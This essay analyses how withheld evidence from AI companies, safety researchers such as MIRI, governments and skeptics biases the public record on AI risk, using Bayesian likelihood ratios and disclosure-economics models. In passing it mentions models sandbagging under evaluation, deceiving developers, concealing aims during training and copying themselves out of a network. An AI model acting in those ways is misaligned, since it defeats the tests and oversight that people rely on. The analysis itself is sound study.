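# Which way secrecy biases the public record on AI risk

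## Who withholds evidence about AI risk, and what bias means here

Advanced AI systems might cause large-scale harm by helping people build weapons or break into computer networks, by failing in ways their makers did not foresee, or by escaping human control. People on every side of the debate over AI risk cite evidence such as test results, incident reports, experiments on how models behave, and arguments about where the technology is going. An outsider, meaning anyone without access to the files of the AI companies or of the government agencies that test their models, sees only part of that evidence. Several groups with different motives decide which part.

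According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, developers keep private much of what they know about their models' training data, the safety problems that arose during development, and the results of internal tests. The leading companies also run internal systems more capable than any they offer the public. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored thirteen developers out of 100 for openness and found an average of about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of that fall may be because the team rewrote its indicators and added new companies, but some developers did stop disclosing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for instance, gave figures for training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies published a good deal about their tests of capabilities and risks,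 though often with too little detail on method for anyone else to repeat them.

Whether these gaps make AI look safer or more dangerous than it is depends on what evidence is missing. Here, the *public record* means everything about AI risk that an outsider can read and check: papers, official reports, testimony, evaluations, and system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model's tests and safeguards. *Alarming evidence* is a finding that is more likely if the risk is high than if it is low, and *reassuring evidence* is a finding that is more likely if the risk is low. An anecdote that is equally likely in either case is neither, however frightening it is.

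The public record has a *tilt toward alarm* if it suggests more risk than the full evidence, published and unpublished, would, and a *tilt toward complacency* if it suggests less. The *publication rate* is the probability that a finding of a given kind reaches the public record. A small record can still be a fair sample, with no tilt either way, if alarming and reassuring findings have the same publication rate.

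### Four groups and their reasons

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for discussing deliberate silence. Bostrom (2009), in *Information Hazards*, defined an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Convergence Analysis notes in *What are information hazards?* that, because the definition requires only a risk, publishing work on a technology that looks dangerous creates a hazard in this sense even if the technology later proves harmless. Bostrom's catalogue of such hazards is broad enough to cover the motives of all four groups that withhold evidence about AI.

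Safety researchers, who work on keeping AI systems under control, sometimes hold back ideas that could also make AI more powerful. Bostrom called this risk an idea hazard, because a general idea may be all a well-prepared developer needs. The best-known case is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that decided to keep most of its results internal by default. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) cites not only the fear of speeding up AI but also speed, focus and the doubtful value of sharing half-formed thoughts, so some of the unpublished work is probably unfinished.

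AI companies hold back training methods, data and internal results, mainly to stop competitors from copying them. They bind staff and contractors with *nondisclosure agreements*, contracts that forbid a person or organisation to reveal specified information. They also make *redactions*, removing passages from a published document with or without stating a reason. California's frontier AI law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets developers redact required safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

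Governments withhold information that could help an enemy. *Classification* is a government's legal restriction of information, on national security grounds, to people with clearance, and it can apply to work that began with nothing secret in it. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a collection of unsigned responses from biosecurity experts, one expert explained that a contractor who discovers a new vulnerability on government work may have to classify the discovery immediately. Such a rule withholds findings according to their content, since a contractor who looks for a vulnerability and finds none may have nothing to classify. Governments also withhold documents without classifying them. Under the California law, companies report serious incidents to a state office, and the public cannot obtain those reports through a records request.

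The fourth group is the skeptics, people who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely. Few of them have secret files, but the record is missing the arguments they never wrote down. Bostrom observed that serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts crackpots, because working on it at all could make them look flaky. A computer scientist who finds the case for catastrophe weak may therefore see little to gain from spending a year on a careful rebuttal.

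### A biased record, a biased reader, a biased researcher

People who complain of "bias" in this debate often confuse three faults that need different remedies. The first is a gap between what people have found and what they have published. The second is readers' misinterpretation of the record, as when they see no published account of a dangerous failure and conclude that none occurred, or treat every redaction as proof of a cover-up. The third is a flaw in the research itself. A tester who makes only a half-hearted attempt to draw out what a model can do will report a low score, and publishing the full work will not correct it.

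Honest researchers with no stake in the outcome can still leave a biased record if something makes one kind of result harder to publish. *Crying wolf* (2024), a set of ten studies with 5,342 participants in all, shows one way this could happen. It reports that people hesitate to warn of unlikely but large-scale risks because they expect blame if the danger never comes. The effect appeared among AI researchers, local policymakers and legal experts, and it was stronger when the person warning was alone or the risk was speculative. People who hesitate for this reason may judge the danger accurately and still say less than they think.

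Conversely, a partisan who publishes all the data behind a slanted paper lets others check and correct it. Bias in the record is therefore separate from the sincerity of its contributors, and evidence of bad faith on either side does not establish which way the record is biased.

### Withheld findings and bare claims

When a company tests a model and publishes nothing, outsiders may not know that evidence is missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reported that in the meantime it was unclear to outsiders whether the company had done any safety testing.

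A *bare claim* is a conclusion made public without the evidence for it. Outsiders can confirm that somebody made the claim, but they can't check the evidence behind it. A withheld finding has no effect on readers, while the effect of a bare claim depends on how much they trust the speaker. One reader may treat "we have seen worrying results" as nearly as good as the results, while another takes the missing evidence as a sign that the case is weak.

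Claims can alarm people even when the evidence for them isn't public. In *Exaggerating the risks*, David Thorstad (2023) examined public estimates by leading effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good) that put the chance of an existential catastrophe from biological causes by 2100 at between 1.0 and 3.3 percent. Thorstad thought these estimates were a bit too high. Much of the reasoning behind them was not public, and Thorstad had trouble getting anyone to say directly what the threat was supposed to be.

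Bare claims can also reassure. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish tests of dangerous capabilities and conclude that their models are safe enough. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, the companies usually don't explain why the results, which often look strong, indicate safety. These claims are only partly bare, because the companies do publish the scores.

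### Four kinds of claim, and a secret that cuts two ways

"AI risk" covers several questions, and one finding can bear on them in opposite directions. It helps to keep four kinds of claim apart:

- claims about what models can do, such as whether one can guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work;
- claims about how models behave, such as whether one deceives its users or acts differently under test;
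- claims about how well safeguards work, such as whether filters and monitoring stop a determined misuser;
- claims about what will happen in the long run, such as whether people will keep control of much more capable systems.

Evidence for one kind of claim may be of little use in judging another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. Someone who saw only the benchmark scores, which measured ability, would have missed the change in behaviour.

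Testing a model before a company adds safeguards measures what the model can do, while testing it afterwards measures what an ordinary user can get out of it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper, argues that either result alone can mislead, and finds that companies rarely test both versions. An outsider who sees only the later result cannot tell what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

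Suppose a company discovers that its new model loses track of its instructions during long tasks, and keeps quiet because rivals would use the fact in their advertising. Its silence makes the model look both more capable and better behaved than it is. The finding is reassuring about capability, since a model that cannot follow a plan for a day will struggle to run a long cyberattack. But it is alarming about behaviour, because the forgotten instructions may include the one that forbids deleting files without permission. Its long-run significance depends on whether the fault fades as models improve.

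Real cases can be just as hard to interpret. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, which summarises a *Financial Times* investigation, reports that former Google DeepMind researchers described the company holding back work that showed weaker performance by its own models, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Without the papers, outsiders cannot tell whether "weakness" meant a missing skill or a missing protection. Even a published low score can be ambiguous, because models in experiments have done worse under evaluation than elsewhere, a pattern known as sandbagging.

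### Two rival expectations

People who follow the subject often guess that companies hide the worst evidence, so that the truth is grimmer than the public record. The plainest statement of this view is an open letter of June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, from thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous. They wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can and cannot do, whether their protective measures are adequate, and how serious the various risks are. They argued that the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that confidentiality agreements barred employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. If they are right, bad news is less likely to be published than good news. The reluctance to warn described in *Crying wolf* would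 bias the record in the same direction.

The other guess is that the risk is lower than the public record suggests, because secrecy keeps critics from finding the mistakes in weak arguments. One of the experts who spoke to 80,000 Hours was usually unimpressed by the secrets colleagues shared, and suspected severe errors in threat models that too few people could inspect. Another thought the full story of building a biological weapon was much less exciting than the rumours. A project imagined as two months in a garage would take years, cost a great deal and probably end in arrest. If so, publishing the missing details would make the risk look smaller. Bostrom defines information hazards as involving *true* information, so anyone who withholds a threat model as an information hazard has assumed that it is correct, which is what outsiders want to check.

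Both guesses rest on limited evidence. The letter is itself largely a bare claim. Its signatories did not reveal what the non-public information showed, and they mentioned the systems' limitations as well as their capabilities. CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a commentary from a Northwestern University centre, criticised a letter by former OpenAI employees for focusing on nondisclosure agreements instead of the dangers. The examples on the other side come mostly from biosecurity, where a recipe or a genetic sequence can be dangerous in itself, and they may not apply to a company's tests of its own model.

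The two expectations can also both be right about different groups. Companies might be withholding alarming test results while campaigners withhold poor arguments. Each line of reasoning can also support the opposite conclusion. *On closed-door AI safety research* raises the possibility that a laboratory may keep a good safety technique private so that less careful competitors cannot catch up. Its systems would then be safer than outsiders have reason to think. And a company's assurance of safety can rest on undisclosed weak reasoning as easily as a campaigner's warning can.

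Motives alone will not settle which way secrecy biases the record, but disclosures could. If companies have been hiding the worst evidence, informed readers should on the whole raise their estimates of the risk when withheld material comes out. If secrecy has been shielding weak arguments that the risk is high, they should lower them. Such material appears when archives open, courts release documents, outside reviewers read the text behind a redaction, or independent testers repeat a company's evaluation. It is seldom a fair sample of what is withheld, because people leak what they find shocking and reviewers usually see only what a company agrees to show them.

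Counts would also help. From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly anonymised summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. These are largely limited to cases of injury, death, loss of control or a model deceiving its own developer. Still, anyone could compare the total with the incidents that companies had already made public to estimate a publication rate for this one kind of alarming finding. Estimating the rate for reassuring findings would need a matching count of internal tests that found no problems.

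## How to work out which way withheld evidence tilts a record

To estimate which way a record tilts, a person needs rough publication rates for alarming and reassuring findings, and a measure of how far each finding should move a reader. The usual measure starts from the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of getting the finding if the risk is high divided by the probability of getting it if the risk is low. For example, if a test for deceptive behaviour gives a bad result 60 percent of the time when the risk is high and 40 percent when it is low, a bad result has a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

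A reader multiplies their odds by that number. Someone who began at even odds moves to 1.5 to one, which is a 60 percent chance that the risk is high. A second bad result from an unrelated test of the same quality takes them to 2.25 to one, or 69 percent. A reassuring result with a likelihood ratio of 0.8 brings them down to 1.8 to one.

Multiplying gets awkward with dozens of findings, so statisticians take the natural logarithm of each ratio and add the logarithms. The bad result has a *log-likelihood ratio* of about +0.4, and the reassuring one has about −0.2. A finding that is equally likely in either case scores zero.

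Whether a piece of news is good or bad does not depend on what the reader believed beforehand. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved that one observation is more favourable than another for every starting belief exactly when its likelihood ratios are higher. In one of Milgrom's examples, a system has an unknown failure rate, and any period without a failure is good news. An optimist and a pessimist about AI who agree on the likelihoods should therefore change their views in the same direction after reading the same result, though they may still disagree widely.

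### From findings to a tilt

Suppose researchers have made n_A alarming findings, each with a log-likelihood ratio of +a, and n_R reassuring findings, each with a log-likelihood ratio of −r. The full evidence adds up to n_A·a − n_R·r. If alarming findings have a publication rate of p_A and reassuring ones a rate of p_R, the expected total in the public record is n_A·a·p_A − n_R·r·p_R. Subtracting the full total from the public one gives the tilt:

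expected tilt = n_R·r·(1−p_R) − n_A·a·(1−p_A)

The tilt is the weight of the withheld reassuring evidence minus the weight of the withheld alarming evidence. If the result is positive, the record tilts toward alarm, and if it is negative, toward complacency.

Adding log-likelihood ratios is valid only if the findings are independent once the true level of risk is fixed. Ten tests that share one faulty scoring script are closer to one finding than to ten. The formula also assumes that a finding's chance of publication depends only on whether it is alarming or reassuring, but a censor may also care how strong it is. Suppose ten alarming findings have a total weight of 4.0, with one weighing 2.2 and the other nine 0.2 each. A company that withholds only the largest has published 90 percent of its alarming findings. The formula uses the average weight of 0.4, so it estimates the lost weight at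 0.4 when the real loss is 2.2. Publication rates are therefore more useful when they are based on the weight of the findings rather than the number of them.

Suppose a company has ten alarming findings of strength 0.4 and twenty reassuring ones of strength 0.2. Each side adds up to 4.0, so the full evidence would leave a reader's view unchanged. At first, half of the alarming findings and 40 percent of the reassuring ones reach the public. Then the company's legal department starts reviewing the alarming findings that are due for publication and approves 60 percent of them.

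| | Before legal review | After legal review |
|---|---|---|
| Publication rate, alarming (p_A) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Publication rate, reassuring (p_R) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Alarming weight withheld | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Reassuring weight withheld | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Tilt | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Effect on the odds of high risk | multiplied by about 1.5 | multiplied by about 0.67 |

The lawyers' motive determines which way they push the record, but not which way it ends up leaning. If they had passed 80 percent of the alarming findings, the record would have had no tilt. If they had passed 90 percent, it would have leaned toward alarm, even though everyone in the legal department wanted the company to look safe. To work out which way the record leans, an outsider also has to know about the other filters, including any that hold back good news.

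A record can also tilt when both kinds of finding are published at the same rate. Suppose there are twenty alarming findings of strength 0.4 and twenty reassuring ones of strength 0.2, which total +4.0. If half of each kind is published, the published total is only +2.0. The record has the right mix of findings but too few of them, so it understates the risk. Equal publication rates give zero tilt only when the full evidence is balanced. This tilt is easy to correct, because a reader who knows that both rates are one half can double the published total.

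### What a reader can learn from silence

The formula describes a reader who takes the record at face value. Readers can do better by also considering what is missing. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer can make only true statements but may leave things out. For example, the arguer can mention that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. The buyer does not have to accept the arguer's conclusion, because the buyer can also consider what the arguer could have said but did not.

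Suppose everyone knows that a company has run a certain safety test. The test comes out alarming with probability 0.8 if the risk is high and 0.2 if it is low. The company publishes alarming results 30 percent of the time and reassuring results 90 percent of the time. There are two ways for the public to hear nothing:

- If the risk is high, the probability of silence is 0.8 × 0.7 for a withheld alarming result plus 0.2 × 0.1 for a withheld reassuring one, which makes 0.58.
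- If the risk is low, it is 0.2 × 0.7 plus 0.8 × 0.1, which makes 0.22.

The likelihood ratio of silence is 0.58 divided by 0.22, or about 2.6. A published alarming result would have a ratio of 4, so hearing nothing is nearly as worrying here as hearing bad news. If the publication rates were swapped, the ratio would be about 0.4 and silence would be reassuring. If the rates were equal, silence would be equally likely under high and low risk, and the reader would learn nothing from it.

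The calculation assumes we know that the company ran the test. If the chance that it did is only 50 percent, the probability of silence rises to 0.79 under high risk and 0.61 under low risk, and the ratio drops to about 1.3. A list of the tests that companies have run, even without results, would therefore make their silence much more informative.

A reader who knew the list of tests and the exact publication rates would be less certain because of the withholding, but their estimates would be right on average. Real readers have to guess the rates, and a wrong guess can introduce a new bias. For example, someone who thinks companies bury nearly all their bad results will treat a gap in a system card as strong evidence of a bad result, even when the gap has an innocent cause.

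Historians use similar reasoning, called an argument from silence, when they conclude that an event did not happen because a writer who should have mentioned it did not. Milstead used Bayesian updating, the method described above, to judge such an argument in Walter Richard Cassels's book *Supernatural Religion*. The assumption that the writer would have mentioned the event needs the most care. For example, someone might argue that no AI model has ever copied itself out of a company's network, since no company has reported it. If companies would report such an escape 95 percent of the time, their silence should divide a reader's odds that one has happened by 20. If they would report it 30 percent of the time, their silence should lower those odds by less than a third.

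The same caution applies to missing arguments. In *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, Eva and Hartmann (2017) argued on Bayesian grounds that, under certain conditions, the absence of an argument for a hypothesis is a good argument against it. A skeptic might point out that nobody has published a convincing account of how an AI catastrophe would happen. That absence is weaker evidence against catastrophe if people who thought they had such an account would have kept it private. Likewise, the lack of a thorough published rebuttal is weak evidence for catastrophe if the people best able to write one see no reason to bother.

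### Why silence ought to unravel

Economists have shown that under ideal conditions, nobody gains by withholding information. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained this with boxes of apples. The seller knows how many apples each box holds, from zero to 100, and may stay silent or be vague but may not lie. If the label says "at least six", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. Sellers therefore do best to state the true number.

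Economists call this process unraveling. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford slides by Smith, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only those with 3.8 or more reveal their grades. The average among the silent students is then 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 would rather disclose than have employers assume they have a 2.9. Once they do, the average among those still silent falls to 2.45, and everyone above 2.45 discloses too. This continues until only the student with the lowest grades has no reason to disclose.

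If AI companies were in this position, nobody would have to force them to publish their safety tests. The public would assume that a silent company had the worst possible result, so every company with a better one would publish it. But the conditions are demanding. Milgrom proved a similar theorem for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product, and said the buyer must be able to tell when the salesman is hiding something. In effect, the buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

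Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few of the salesman's observations. In one equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing what it does, the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. The buyer expects this and assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst thing reported. A system card has limited space and people will read only so much of it, so a company could fill one with accurate results and still leave out the most important. A reader who knew how many test results the company had chosen from would be harder to fool.

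### Costs and plausible ignorance

Unraveling stops short if disclosure is costly. Suppose that AI companies have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that publishing a score costs a company as much as losing ten points of reputation. The cost might come from exposing a trade secret or creating an information hazard. In the model that Verrecchia published in 1983, which Smith sets out, companies disclose only if their scores are above a threshold T that satisfies

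T − c = the average score among companies at or below T

where c is the cost. With these numbers the threshold is 20. Companies below 20 keep quiet, and readers correctly take their average score to be 10. A company with a score of 15 would gain five points by publishing and lose ten, so it stays silent even though readers think it is worse than it is. If the cost reached 50 points, no company would publish at all.

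Smith notes that this model is often criticized for assuming that the cost of disclosure is the same for every result. That assumption probably doesn't hold for AI. A detailed finding that a model can help design a pathogen is more dangerous to publish than a finding that it cannot, so a company might withhold the alarming result even if it had no wish to look safe. In several of the models Smith surveys, firms also tend to withhold good news that would encourage their competitors, such as strong demand for a product they all sell. Buyers who took such a firm's silence as a sign of bad news would be wrong.

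Unraveling also fails if the company may have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers would withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. In the version of Dye's model that Smith presents, outsiders cannot tell a manager with bad news from one with no news, and a manager with no news cannot prove it. Suppose safety scores span the same range, disclosure has no cost, and there is a 50 percent chance that a company never ran the test. Companies that ran it and scored below about 41 stay silent, because outsiders cannot tell them from untested companies, whose systems are average. If the chance that a company never ran the test falls to 20 percent, the threshold drops to about 31.

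Outsiders were in roughly this position over the missing safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a law required companies to run a test, they could no longer claim not to know the results, even if the law let them keep those results private. A visible redaction has the same effect on a smaller scale, because it shows that there was something to remove.

Smith cites research which found that these models can't account for how often companies volunteer bad news in their forecasts. Managers may do so because they want a reputation for candour, or because they fear that investors will sue them if they stay quiet. AI companies have similar reasons to publish some embarrassing results, so a system card that includes bad news may still leave some out.

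Grossman's buyers know that every seller wants the box to look full. An AI company's aim is less obvious, because a result that frightens a regulator may impress an investor. A reader who does not know which audience the company had in mind cannot tell whether a missing capability test suggests that the model did alarmingly well or disappointingly badly.

### Whether opposed interests cancel out

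Opposite biases don't always cancel out, even if companies publish the reassuring findings and their critics publish the alarming ones. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied parties who try to influence a decision maker with verifiable information. They found that a sophisticated decision maker who knows the relevant questions and what each party wants may not need competition between parties, since suspicion of a single party can be enough. Competition is not generally enough for a decision maker who is naive or poorly informed. But if the parties' interests are opposed strongly enough, the decision maker can manage with less knowledge and sophistication.

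The tilt also depends on who holds the evidence. In the example of ten alarming and twenty reassuring findings, suppose that a company and its critics each hold half of each kind and publish only what suits them. Half of each kind comes out, so the tilt is zero. If the company instead holds nine-tenths of each kind, it publishes 18 reassuring findings and the critics publish their single alarming one. The tilt is then −3.2, enough to divide the odds of high risk by about 25, even though the two sides' interests are just as opposed as before.

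Tests of unreleased models are close to the second case, because outsiders cannot repeat them without access. Arguments about whether people will keep control of AI in the long run fit it less well, because anyone can make or criticise them without a company's files. Opponents also sometimes want the same thing kept secret. For example, a company and a safety researcher who agree on little else may both prefer that nobody publish a way to make models more capable.

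Competition can change what a company is willing to disclose, but more AI companies will not necessarily mean more openness. Smith reports that models of disclosure among rival firms give very different results depending on their assumptions, including whether the rivals are already in the market and whether the secret concerns costs or demand.

### How selective sharing can mislead without hiding anything

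Someone can mislead the public without suppressing any results. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) showed this with a computer simulation based on the tobacco industry's campaign to cast doubt on the harms of smoking. Simulated scientists choose between two actions. Everyone knows that action A succeeds half the time. Action B is slightly better, but the scientists are unsure whether it is better or worse. In each round they try the action they favour several times, share the results with their colleagues and update their beliefs. A group of policymakers runs no experiments and starts out doubtful about B, but learns from some of the scientists.

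The simulation then adds a propagandist, who passes on to the policymakers only those of the scientists' results in which B happened to do badly. Every result is genuine, and the propagandist has no influence on the research. Even so, in many runs the scientists correctly settled on B while the policymakers became nearly certain that A was better. Without the propagandist, the policymakers usually settled on B too, a little later than the scientists.

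The propagandist had less success when policymakers listened to a larger share of the scientists, when B was much better than A, or when each experiment was large. Large experiments rarely give the wrong answer by chance, so there is little misleading material to pass on. Adding scientists did not generally protect policymakers if each one still listened to the same number of scientists, because the extra scientists also produced more flukes. Long scientific debates could also help the propagandist by giving them more time.

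Weatherall and colleagues also modeled a propagandist who runs experiments and publishes only the convenient ones. With a fixed budget, the best strategy was to make each study as small as possible. Suppose B succeeds 55 percent of the time and the propagandist can afford 1,000 trials. One study with all 1,000 would almost certainly show that B is better, leaving the propagandist nothing to publish. If each trial is a separate study, the propagandist can publish about 450 failures and none of the successes.

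An AI company could do something similar by running a noisy safety test many times with slightly different prompts and reporting only the runs that showed no problems. A campaigner could do it by publishing only the most disturbing of several thousand transcripts. The propagandist in the simulation promotes the wrong answer, but selective reporting works the same way for either side. It can also mislead without bad intentions. Weatherall and colleagues found that journalists who try to be fair by reporting results on both sides can have much the same effect as the propagandist.

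The simulated policymakers update correctly on each result, but they never ask why the propagandist chose to share it, as Yudkowsky's buyer or Grossman's customers would. In the main version, they can also count a result twice if they hear it from both a scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist was less effective, but the pattern stayed broadly the same. The simulation shows that selective sharing can mislead readers who take evidence at face value, but it doesn't show how many real readers do that.

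### When nobody knows the publication rates

For most kinds of evidence about AI risk, nobody has good estimates of p_A and p_R, but some conclusions are still possible without them. The economist Charles Manski is known for an approach to missing data that starts with the extreme cases and adds assumptions one at a time, so readers can see how much of the conclusion comes from each.

Suppose that companies are known to have run 50 safety tests and have published 30 of the results, of which 6 (20 percent) were alarming and 24 reassuring. If all 20 of the missing results were reassuring, the alarming share for all 50 tests would be 12 percent, and if all of them were alarming it would be 52 percent. Without further assumptions, the true share could be anywhere in that range. A reader who assumes that the missing results are alarming at least as often as the published ones can narrow the range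 to between 20 and 52 percent.

The total weight of the evidence also has upper and lower limits. If each alarming finding counts as +0.4 and each reassuring one as −0.2, the published results add up to −2.4, which is mildly reassuring. With the 20 missing results included, the total could be anywhere from −6.4 to +5.6. It would be above zero only if at least 11 of the missing results were alarming. If exactly 11 were, companies would have published about 35 percent of their alarming results and 73 percent of their reassuring ones. People who disagree about the companies' honesty can argue about whether those figures are believable, which is a narrower question than whether the companies are hiding something.

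These limits depend on knowing that there were 50 tests. If the number is unknown, there could be any number of missing results of either kind, and the range has no ends. A reader can then work from rough limits on the publication rates instead. The tilt can be rewritten in terms of the published weight on each side, W_A for alarm and W_R for reassurance:

expected tilt = W_R·(1−p_R)/p_R − W_A·(1−p_A)/p_A

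In the earlier example, before the lawyers stepped in, the published weights were 2.0 for alarm and 1.6 for reassurance. Suppose a reader is confident only that p_A is between 0.3 and 0.6 and p_R is between 0.4 and 0.8. The tilt could then be anywhere from −4.3 to +1.1, so the reader can't tell its direction. Now suppose an outside audit of redacted passages shows that p_A is no higher than 0.4. The withheld alarm must then weigh at least 3.0 and the withheld reassurance at most 2.4, so the record tilts toward complacency, even though the reader still doesn't know either rate exactly.

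## Safety researchers who keep capability ideas private

Nobody knows how many ideas AI safety researchers are withholding, so outsiders can't put limits on this missing evidence in the way just described. But they can read the researchers' stated reasons for secrecy and, in MIRI's case, several later accounts of what the private work achieved.

Safety researchers keep some ideas private partly because their work overlaps with *capability* work, which makes AI systems able to do more. To explain how an advanced AI could go wrong, a researcher may have to explain how someone could build it. Suppose a researcher believes that combining two existing methods would produce a system that can plan months ahead, and that such a system would learn to conceal its aims during training. Other safety researchers would want to check the second claim, but it makes little sense without the first, which suggests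 what to build next. The researcher may publish neither claim, or say only that there are private reasons to worry.

### MIRI's policy and its reasons

MIRI announced its policy, which it called "nondisclosed-by-default", in November 2018. Staff could still explicitly decide to release a result, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. AI researchers routinely post their papers online before peer review. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the policy the most extreme reaction to worries about openness that its reporters had yet seen.

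MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions, such as what it means to aim an AI system at a goal. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, used two comparisons to explain why publishing the answers might be harmful. Interval arithmetic, which calculates an upper and a lower bound for each result, makes a computation more trustworthy but no faster, so its discoverer could share it without speeding up AI. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares thought MIRI should spread its insights as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, but that the case for publishing was much less clear if they were like probability theory. He thought it was very difficult to tell in advance which kind an insight would be, and favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

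Soares also wrote that MIRI's staff had noticed themselves flinching away from ideas whose consequences for capabilities they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. The new policy let them explore ideas without first worrying about publication.

Soares listed the drawbacks MIRI expected from keeping its research private: less feedback from outside scientists, fewer chances to try out new colleagues, and donors who could not tell whether the work deserved support. The loss of feedback matters most here because it makes mistakes in the private work more likely to go uncorrected.

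A default of secrecy also makes silence less informative to outsiders. If a group publishes everything except its dangerous ideas, a gap in its output suggests that it has found something dangerous, but a gap means very little if the group withholds nearly everything. Under the exception in MIRI's policy, successes were probably more likely to be published than failures, because a safety method that works has an obvious benefit to anyone who reads about it, while a failed one mostly saves other people time. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complained that, as a result, nobody really knew what MIRI had tried, or what had failed, in some research areas.

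### What came of the private work

In the 2018 announcement, Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the new research to fail soon, and that some hoped it might lead to a way of tackling all the basic problems of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). Outsiders could not check whether this optimism was justified.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the private project Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". MIRI had been looking for a new foundation for AI that would be easier to align than gradient descent, the trial-and-error adjustment used to train neural networks. Soares and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their main effort. Soares was unsure whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. Most of MIRI's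 other research also remained private, and MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of the whole.

The failure of MIRI's project is alarming because its method might have made advanced AI safer, but it is only weak evidence that alignment is extremely hard. If a project this ambitious would fail 95 percent of the time when alignment is extremely hard and 80 percent of the time when it is easier, its failure has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. The news is also mildly reassuring about capabilities, since the project does not seem to have found a quicker way to build powerful AI, though MIRI probably would not have announced one. Other researchers learned from the announcement that the project had failed, but not enough to work out why.

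Thomas Kwa, who worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, gave a more detailed account of a later project in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023). Kwa's team could not pass on Soares's ideas without permission. They were free to share their own, but because the project was meant to teach them Soares's way of thinking, they often couldn't tell whose idea was whose. Sharing anything would have required a long discussion about where each part came from, which discouraged them from sharing at all. Soares also kept most of his detailed models from the team because the models were close to capability insights.

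The team feared that their way of thinking would spread through other safety researchers to OpenAI and speed up its work. Kwa later estimated that there was roughly a 15 percent chance that the mindset would be useful to AI developers and, if it was, a 15 to 50 percent chance that it would reach them, depending on how freely the team talked. Together these give a risk of about 2 to 8 percent. Kwa had earlier put the chance of usefulness at 45 percent, which would have made the risk roughly 7 to 23 percent. In hindsight, Kwa thought the team had been too cautious and that its secrets were probably not very dangerous because the research had got stuck.

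More recently, MIRI employee Duncan Sabien wrote in the discussion of *MIRI’s 2025 fundraiser* that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had resulted in "(essentially) nothing". Sabien also thought people overestimated how much of MIRI's silence came from fear of speeding up AI. In Sabien's account, that fear led to the closed research policy, but MIRI published no full list of its outputs and spending because it wanted the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one at length.

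These accounts suggest that much of what MIRI withheld was unfinished or unsuccessful, but they are not a fair sample. Kwa became more willing to talk because a year of work had produced nothing impressive. A team that had found something dangerous would have become less willing. Under a policy like this, failed ideas are more likely to be published than powerful ones, so the secrets that come out will tend to look harmless even if a few of those still withheld are not.

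Like MIRI, the AI safety company Conjecture has adopted such rules. It published them in its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, partly so that outsiders could hold it to them. A published policy helps readers interpret an organisation's silence, but it doesn't show how many ideas the organisation has withheld. Surveys of the field don't show this either. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* tried to list everything people were working on, but left out the secret work.

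### Jessica Taylor's objection

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued that social and financial pressures were pushing people to say that powerful AI was near. Part of her argument was that if powerful AI is near, ideas about how to build it are dangerous, so people who expect it soon have a reason to keep their evidence to themselves. Outsiders then can't examine the evidence and nobody can show that it is wrong, so the belief survives and continues to justify the secrecy.

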